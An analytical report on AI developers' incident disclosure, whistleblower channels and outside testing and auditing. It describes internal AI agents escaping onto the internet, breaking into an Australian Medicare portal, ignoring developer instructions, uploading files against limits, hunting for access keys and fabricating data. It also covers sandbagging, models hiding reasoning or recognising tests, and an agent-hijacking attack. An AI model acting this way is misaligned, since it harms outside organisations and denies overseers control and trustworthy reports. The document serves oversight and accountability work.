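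The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in an edition that covered evidence up to 3 June. OpenAI's agents had already been escaping onto the internet by then, but none of the reviewers could have known. The same edition, however, advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using models internally before it used them widely, "rather than after". The reviewers had correctly identified this gap in OpenAI's risk assessment from outside, even though they couldn't tell what was going wrong.

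The indexes are therefore more useful as lists of missing safeguards than as rankings of safety. The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its own views. Companies earn credit for answering its survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. A company trying to build superintelligence is unlikely to sign that statement.

### Late documents, dangerous details and unreleased models

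In 2025 several companies released models before publishing safety documents for them. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, about three weeks before its model card, which is Google's name for a system card. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a card and said it wasn't a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a card in August.

A delay in publishing test results matters even if the company has done the tests. If a company must publish by launch day, it has to finish testing by then, and outsiders can object before millions of people depend on the model. Since January 2026, California law has required frontier developers to publish a report on a new model no later than its release. A launch-day report with too little detail is now a greater risk than a missing one.

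Publishing some information would help attackers. Criminals could immediately exploit a software flaw published before the owner had fixed it, so security researchers usually tell the owner privately and publish later. OpenAI promised to do roughly the same with flaws in other people's software in its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that AI agents find. According to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI added a five-stage plan in October 2026 under which the people who maintain the software decide who learns of a flaw first.

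This practice shows how narrow the case for secrecy is. An unfixed flaw is a good reason to delay telling the public until the owner has fixed it, but it doesn't justify any delay in telling the owner.

Transparency is harder to get for internal models because no release date forces a company to publish anything. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack would probably never have had a system card, since OpenAI didn't mean to release it. Companies can also be selective about what they disclose. The internal model for long-running tasks that OpenAI wrote about in July had also disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, thezvi recounts that OpenAI announced the proof about two months before it disclosed the model's failures. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing the failures at all, but the public mostly sees what companies volunteer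 about internal models, and companies have more reason to volunteer a mathematical proof than a failure.

### The Medicare portal

Another internal OpenAI model, working as an agent without the usual safeguards, broke into an Australian government website in June 2026. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. When it couldn't get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. There it found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

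The agent read parts of the portal's internal files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Officials in Canberra rated the impact as low.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | What happened |
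|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, keeps for security tip-offs |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |
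| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises to a parliamentary inquiry |

The 84 days between the breach and the email included two delays. For roughly the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done, which was a failure of monitoring. It found out only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to search old records. It then knew for at least 29 days without telling the owner of the portal.

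Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't reported it. Kwon's explanation is believable, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but it isn't a good excuse, because the server had a hole anybody could have used and the agency didn't need a full account of the agent's behaviour to take it offline.

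OpenAI made things worse by emailing a public inbox, though the government was slow too. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible, admitted staff checked the inbox only once a day. The portal stayed online for five days after the email arrived. On 18 September, the agency's security chief said he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything without mutual consent. By then the portal was offline, so security was a much weaker reason for silence, and both OpenAI and the government had reputations to protect.

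### OpenAI's incident-disclosure framework

On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents, after another case that it had not disclosed. Reuters had reported that OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and that company officials knew. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI then promised criteria for unauthorised activity that falls short of a security breach.

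OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* defines its subject broadly. As Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes the rules, misalignment means any behaviour that doesn't fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. Any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then work out what happened, what they still don't know, whether it affected anyone outside the company and whether to tell the public. They put each case on one of three tracks:

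- If a case needs little further work, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, OpenAI aims to publish within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those that affect other organisations, go on a slow track with no fixed deadline. OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice "as soon as possible".

OpenAI released six reports with the framework, some of them embarrassing. In one, an unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions to itself into 27 summaries of its own work, including directions to ignore its developers' messages. In another, agents that had been told to use only local files uploaded a workbook to a public website so other agents could get it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* also describes a model that searched public code for other people's access keys, then made up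 earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. The earliest case dated from October 2025, almost a year before OpenAI made it public.

These rules would not have shortened the first 55 days of the delay in the Medicare disclosure, because nobody had noticed the incident yet. Whether they would have shortened the remaining 29 days depends on the track. If OpenAI had started the clock on 12 August and used the 12-day track, it would have aimed to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed the agency. But the breach affected another organisation, so it belonged on the slow track, where OpenAI could have waited until 10 September without missing a deadline. The Hugging Face attack would have gone on the same track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

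The framework sets firm deadlines for the milder cases but none for those that hurt other people. The reason for flexibility is that a quick public report might expose a flaw the victim hasn't fixed. But OpenAI could have kept the publication date flexible and set a strict deadline for telling the victim. If it had promised to warn affected organisations within three days of documenting a breach, Services Australia would have heard by mid-August.

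The Medicare case was already under way when OpenAI published the framework. OpenAI had emailed the agency six days earlier, but none of the six reports appeared to mention the breach. It's hard to blame OpenAI much for this, because the portal had gone offline only the day before and the agency was still investigating. But OpenAI gave no initial public notice, and the public then learned of the breach from Albanese.

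OpenAI's later promises are closer to what was missing. Kwon said at the hearing that the company now notifies affected parties immediately and updates them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Nine days later Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, said the company reaches out once it is "confident" that it has identified something. He didn't commit to a deadline and said governments should set their own, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* reported. How soon OpenAI reaches out therefore depends largely on how confident it needs to be, and a wish for more certainty caused the delay in August.

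Lehane also said that if OpenAI's review of old records finds an incident, the affected organisations can decide whether the company names them publicly. That is fair to the victims, but when an organisation isn't named, outsiders don't know whom to ask and the incident is harder to check.

The framework is still an improvement on having no rules. It clearly covers the German wiki, which OpenAI had earlier chosen to leave out. According to Reuters, the company also promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". But OpenAI decides which cases to publish, and it said the six reports were neither a full account nor a guide to how often its models misbehave. When California sued two months later, its attorney general referred to 80 known incidents.

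Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot also reported incidents months after they happened, according to *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* in The Indian Express. OpenAI wants to work with other developers, outside researchers and regulators on more objective criteria. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding existing laws would last longer. He pointed out that the US transparency laws passed by then wouldn't have covered these events.

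### What employees can say

Some of the most useful facts about OpenAI's safety work have come from people speaking under oath or to Congress, such as Saunders on the security of GPT-4 and Kolter on delayed releases. No system card contained what they revealed. Employees are often the only people outside management who know about problems with an internal model.

Companies need confidentiality clauses to protect their trade secrets, and these clauses stop former employees from revealing non-public information. A non-disparagement clause, which stops them from criticising the company even if everything they say is already public, is much harder to defend on safety grounds because it protects the company's reputation and doesn't prevent the release of dangerous information. The exit agreements that OpenAI promised to change in May 2024 contained non-disparagement clauses.

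The open letter that Saunders and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the following month, *A Right to Warn about Advanced AI*, asked companies to:

- stop using non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
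- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept. An employee would decide whether the other channels had failed, and might be wrong or might publish something that helps an attacker. But confidentiality clauses cover the information that would show whether a company's safeguards work, so staff who can criticise the company without disclosing that information can't prove much. The signatories proposed building a trustworthy anonymous channel first, so that employees would rarely need to go public.

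Companies have been slow to show that they have channels for whistleblowers. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company it assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that OpenAI did so only after press reports about its non-disparagement terms. A year later the institute thought Meta's written policy was reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, still had no clear channel for whistleblowers. California law now protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities, whatever their company's policy.

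OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), whose current version dates from January, asks staff to report safety concerns that discussion with colleagues hasn't resolved. It bans both obvious and subtle retaliation, such as isolating someone, but says that retaliation "does not include honest feedback or performance management". That exception is reasonable, because raising a concern shouldn't protect somebody who does their job badly. But an employee who gets a poor review soon after complaining may find it very hard to prove that the two are connected.

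The September framework gives staff another way to raise problems, but their reports go to OpenAI's own senior safety and alignment leaders. This should work well for a strange result that nobody has looked at yet. It is less suitable for concerns about those leaders' own decisions, such as letting an evaluation continue after finding agents on a message board.

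## Outside testing, review and audit

Companies choose which incidents to publish, and employees who speak up risk their jobs. Outsiders who can examine a model or a company directly rely less on company disclosures and employee reports, provided the company gives them enough access.

People call almost any outside examination an audit, which makes weak checks sound strong. Separating four activities avoids this. A tester gives a model tasks and measures what it can do or how it behaves. A red team attacks the safeguards around a model, such as filters and monitoring, to find out whether they work. A reviewer reads a developer's written risk assessment and judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An auditor compares a company's practices with a stated standard, using evidence the public can't see.

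| Activity | Evidence it needs | Conclusion it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model, ideally including a version that doesn't refuse dangerous tasks, and enough time to get its best performance | This version can do a task, or tends to behave in a certain way, under the test conditions |
| Red teaming safeguards | The safeguards as they run in practice, and preferably knowledge of their design | Certain attacks get through, or a particular team failed to get through in the time it had |
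| Reviewing a risk assessment | The unredacted document, the data behind it, and answers from staff | The evidence does or doesn't support the developer's conclusion, assuming the evidence is accurate |
| Auditing practices | A standard, internal records, interviews and access to systems | The company did or didn't follow the standard in the areas and period the auditor examined |

Testing and red teaming are much better at finding problems than at ruling them out. METR reported in March 2026 that one of its employees had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. If the employee had found none, someone with more time or a different idea might still have found one.

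An audit can mislead people even when the auditor makes no mistakes, because a company may follow a poor standard perfectly. A result from testing, review or audit also provides little information about the other two. For example, someone who measured the hacking skill of OpenAI's models in June 2026 would have learned nothing about the shared service that the company's agents were using to get onto the internet.

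### A proposal for full audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as verifying a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access to non-public information". The paper recommends that audits cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

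They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. An auditor might approve a company's main product and miss an internal model with fewer restrictions. The company might relax a filter or give the model a new tool a week after the auditor leaves. It might also secure its public service but not the systems that store the weights. An audit limited to OpenAI's released products, for example, would have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

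Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence an audit can justify. The levels depend largely on the auditor's access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Grey-box access also lets the auditor examine some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access covers all of them.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Typical access | What it could still miss | Feasible from (as estimated in January 2026) |
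|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions of a model and its reasoning, the ability to switch filters off, a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, any deliberate concealment | Already feasible |
| AAL-2 | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
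| AAL-3 | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, training data, any process, internal messages about safety and security | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Entirely new ways of cheating | Perhaps late 2027 |

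The biggest change comes at AAL-3, where auditors stop assuming that the company isn't actively deceiving them. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Because auditors still make that assumption at both levels, the audits proposed for now would be better at detecting carelessness than deception.

AAL-1 also fits badly with the paper's own definition of an audit, which is based on deep access. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and the paper concedes that some other industries wouldn't call this an audit. Publishing the level alongside the result would help readers see how little the auditor had checked.

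Their eight recommendations come in pairs, aimed at four obstacles:

- To keep quality high, they want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund independent checks on audits. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.
- To increase the number of competent auditors, they propose an accreditation programme and legal protection for researchers and auditors who act in good faith.
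- To give companies reasons to take part, governments should settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks, and should require audits when they buy AI systems.
- To make AAL-3 and AAL-4 possible, funders should pay for research, and the leading companies should try out the methods early.

Companies will probably object more to the staff time an audit takes and to outsiders reading their secrets than to the price, since a $1 million audit is cheap compared with training a frontier model.

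The source of an auditor's pay matters more than the amount. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop their frauds, as a warning about auditors that earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so an AI auditor paid by the companies it examines would depend on a few clients from the start. At AAL-3, the money would have to come from someone other than those companies. The paper's more than 40 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would all get more work if its proposals were adopted, though they have also proposed tighter rules for themselves.

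### Checking one claim with different access

A developer might say that its automated graders never see a model's written reasoning during training. OpenAI's guidelines recommend withholding that reasoning from graders so that models don't learn to hide their cheating.

An outside tester who can only query the finished model can't confirm the claim. The tester could put a hint in a question and check whether the model discloses using it. If the model uses the hint without disclosing it, the tester has reason to ask how the developer trained the model, but such omissions can have other causes. An honest-looking answer could come from a well-trained model or from one that had learned to hide things.

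A reviewer who reads internal documents can confirm that the company has such a rule, that engineers designed the graders to receive only final answers, and that staff recorded no exceptions. This shows that the company did not make up the claim for the public. But the documents describe what staff believe the software does, so they would not reveal an unnoticed bug that sends the whole transcript to the grader.

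An auditor with system access can read the code that prepares the graders' inputs, then check stored inputs from real training runs for any of the model's reasoning. How much this proves depends on how many inputs the auditor checks. A random sample of 300 would miss the problem about 5% of the time if the graders saw the reasoning in 1% of training attempts, and almost 75% of the time if they saw it in 0.1%. Searching every stored input by computer is better, if the company kept them all.

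Even then, the auditor has confirmed the claim only for the training runs they know about. To confirm "never", they would also need records of computing use complete enough to rule out an undisclosed run, which means AAL-3 or above. They would also have to define "see", since a grader might read a summary of the reasoning without reading the reasoning itself.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

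METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times since October 2025. Each time it published a verdict on the overall risk, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it often found Anthropic's argument less convincing than the conclusion.

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the pilot report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4 hadn't crossed a threshold for autonomy. It interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment would depend on. It also asked how far training might have put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

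METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought it was possible but unlikely that the model was doing "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that it never needed to write down, which Anthropic's tests might not reveal.

Anthropic revised the report while METR was reviewing it. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, some of them new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also added some details about how the models differ. The redactions were small, and METR considered them justified.

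In March 2026, METR (2026) published two reviews of the sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. One covered the 11 February version, and the other covered a revision that METR had received on 3 March and expected Anthropic to publish.

#### The disagreement in May

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In May, METR concluded that the report didn't adequately support this.

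Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, coarse questions and poor framing, and because METR's own research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument addressed only whether a model could fully automate AI research, although a model that greatly speeds up the research could also contribute to the danger.

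METR said that, from the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. This is a sensible way to judge a model that people have used for months, but it wouldn't work when a model is new and the company most needs a sound risk report.

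METR also wrote an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, but still found the conclusion inadequately supported.

Anthropic's next report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research and changes to the company's rules on redaction and review. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to METR, but Anthropic's policy now has a rule that responds to acceleration, which would address METR's main objection.

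#### The reviews of October and November

METR's access to the August report varied a lot between its two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called relatively lightweight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

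Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but did neither, and METR didn't change any conclusions. But a veto is a serious weakness in any such arrangement, because the public might never hear of a review the company had blocked.

For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR got a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

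The same work produced a longer assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR spent 11 weeks on it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, so it deserves the same scepticism METR showed in May.

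Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than the review. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy, she wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR could publish such a judgement but had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

Readers can't check much of this for themselves. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that most informed METR's conclusions, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

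The risk of speeding up others' work is a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but a much weaker reason to keep them from a regulator or a second group of reviewers. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a redacted report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. METR did the next best thing and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

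According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors, could have asked for an external review of the August report but hadn't. A review commissioned by the trust would be more independent than one arranged by management, at least if the trust also chose the reviewer.

A company sometimes discovers problems just by preparing for an outside review. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts before it announced in July that its models had breached three organisations. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found some that the search had missed, and these led it to a fourth breach, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

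### The Frontier Risk Report

A review of one company can't show whether its problems are unusual. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers the risk that AI agents working inside a developer start operating without the developer's permission.

METR tested internal models, with access to their written reasoning, and examined non-public evidence about how the companies control their agents. It organised its findings by means (what harm the agents could do), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would get the chance). Each company received a private report. The companies could decide what non-public evidence of theirs METR disclosed, but had no editorial control, according to METR's posts in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR said the companies hadn't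 held back anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

These terms are better than those of the October review, because no company could stop METR from publishing its conclusions. It is also harder for any of the four companies to argue that openness would put it at a disadvantage when its competitors are taking part. But all four volunteered, and xAI wasn't among them.

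METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. About eight weeks later, OpenAI's agents began escaping onto the internet. METR could not have detected escapes that hadn't happened yet, but they are a good argument for the continuous monitoring that Brundage and colleagues want.

### Testing by governments

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its British counterpart is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The agreements were voluntary. In autumn 2026, no law yet required developers to have outsiders evaluate their models, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The EU's AI Act only recommends outside evaluation for large developers.

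Governments have sometimes had better access than private testers. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators could only query a model from outside, while a few projects with government institutes had tried deeper access, including access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. They also report that pre-release tests by CAISI and AISI found safety problems that developers then fixed.

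OpenAI described one such fix in September 2025. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the customer on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

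Outside testing is most useful in cases like this one, where the testers found a specific problem that the company could fix at once. A finding that a model is too willing to exceed its authority is much harder to act on, because the company may have to retrain the model or not release it.

Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. They argue that governments struggle to hire enough experts and to keep up with new models, and that leaving most audits to governments would give one institution an unwise amount of power over AI. The argument for government testers is that they don't depend on developers for business, though they do depend on developers' goodwill as long as their access is voluntary.

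### Why the results may not hold, and what assessors can do

#### Tests and real use

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the problem gets worse as testers move from single models to systems of several agents, because many more things can affect the outcome. The Hugging Face attack involved such a system, with hundreds of cooperating agents.

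Conrad Stosz of Transluce replied that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has. Mallen himself thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal. If he is right, the summer's incidents were less sinister than they might have been. Hugging Face still had to deal with the break-in.

#### Models that recognise tests

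A model may behave better when it can tell that it is being tested. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic acknowledges its models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous skills, for example to improve its chances of release or to avoid closer monitoring. Researchers call this sandbagging. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in situations where they believe nobody is watching.

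Developers are trying to make tests more realistic, but they can't know whether they have succeeded if a model recognizes a test and hides this. A useful alternative is for an auditor to read a sample of records from the model's ordinary internal use. This doesn't solve the problem entirely, since a model may also recognize that the company monitors its ordinary work.

#### Deadlines

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to evaluate GPT-6 Astra in five business days before its release but got four, so it reduced the scope of its work. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blames the companies' bargaining power, because an evaluator who refuses the terms loses access while the company can release the model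 anyway.

The public knows that SecureBio had only four days for its evaluation because of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group chaired by Stosz. The group's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for evaluations and includes questions about those conditions and about conflicts of interest. Several evaluators have adopted it voluntarily. According to SecureBio's disclosure, AEF-1 states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, five times as long as SecureBio had.

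The standard makes rushed work visible, which may embarrass a company, but it doesn't give evaluators more time. Evaluators would have more bargaining power if they all refused to work on rushed schedules, but a developer could then use its own staff or skip the evaluation.

#### Standards and independence

AEF-1 covers the conditions of an evaluation. There is much less agreement about which tests to run, what score is good enough, or what a report must contain. The pledge six technology companies made in September 2026 to work with an independent auditor or evaluator could therefore cover very different kinds of assessment. An auditor can check whether a developer follows its safety framework, but the developer wrote that framework itself.

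Independent assessors are also hard to find. METR has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies, because it uses their products for free and works with their unreleased models. It shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with AI company employees. Robin Bloomfield, who helped found the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met during their careers. He is right, and this makes the source of an assessor's money more important. METR said in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so an assessor can do this work on a large scale without charging the companies.

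#### The risks of giving outsiders access

A developer can reasonably ask an assessor to meet strict security requirements before sharing anything valuable. Anthropic's four breaches all happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and AISI reported a separate incident during its own test of Claude Mythos 5. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

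Other industries protect sensitive material by having outsiders work on site, on monitored computers, and by splitting secrets between members of a team. Anthropic and AISI have also helped try out a system that runs evaluations inside a protected area of a chip, so that the tester can't copy the model and the developer can't see the test. According to Brundage and colleagues, it had worked only on small systems not in commercial use. For now, an assessor who needs to see the most sensitive material generally has to go to the company.

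## Evaluators working inside the companies

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them roughly the same access as an employee. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. OpenAI added a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

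Earlier outside testers had much less access than embedded evaluators. OpenAI has let other organisations test early versions of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged outside tests of skills such as deception and hacking. These testers answer a question about one model and then leave, while an embedded evaluator can follow a model through training, watch how the company decides to release it, and ask new questions along the way. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) adds that embedded evaluators can check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and find its blind spots.

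Visiting evaluators can have trouble getting the records they need, as happened in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The researchers from METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six. According to Reuters, they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Someone with standing access to the records could have started looking for the missing transcripts on the first day.

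### What employee-level access means

A company can grant some parts of employee-level access without the others:

- Models and training checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at intervals during training. By comparing checkpoints, an evaluator can find out when a bad habit appeared.
- Code, which determines what the training and monitoring software really does.
- Internal documents, such as incident reports and the papers that managers read before approving a release.
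- Staff, who know which documents are out of date and what nobody wrote down.
- Internal messaging, where people discuss a problem before anyone has decided whether it is worth reporting.
- Time, ideally enough to follow a model from training to release.
- The right to publish.

Giving evaluators access to internal messaging could have mattered in June 2026, when OpenAI's staff found agents using an unauthorised message board and decided that the evaluation didn't have to stop. If staff discussed this on the company's messaging system, an evaluator who could read the discussion might have questioned the decision two weeks before the attack. An outside tester with access only to the model would not have known about the decision.

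The right to publish is the only one of these rights that ordinary employees don't have. An evaluator with just an employee's rights could learn a great deal about a company but couldn't tell the public any of it. Amodei and Altman were therefore promising an employee's access and an outsider's freedom to speak, and the freedom to speak proved harder to agree on.

### The negotiations over publication

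On 5 October, about three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. One of them said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

The companies were worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to their rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. The worry is reasonable, since a researcher who has spent months reading OpenAI's training code would still remember it when working at Anthropic. Evaluators have some safeguards of their own. For example, METR (2026) sorts sensitive information into six confidentiality levels and withholds information at the strictest level from most of its own staff.

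Such rules reduce leaks, but they don't help much when the confidential information is also the evidence of risk. For example, if a company has found a way to train models much faster, its rivals would want to know how, and the public has good reason to want to know how dangerous the method is. Having a company employee sit in on interviews would also protect secrets, but it would seriously weaken the interviews, because staff are less likely to criticise a manager in front of a colleague.

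Both companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

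Reuters relied on anonymous sources for its account of the negotiations, but neither company flatly denied it. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators. OpenAI's reply leaves it a lot of control, because removing evidence from a report can make it less convincing even if the company has no say over the wording. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

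Evaluators had meanwhile published their own minimum conditions in a letter. They asked for control over their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The requests had no legal force, and the White House accord that both companies signed in late September didn't specify how independent reviews should work.

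### The agreements

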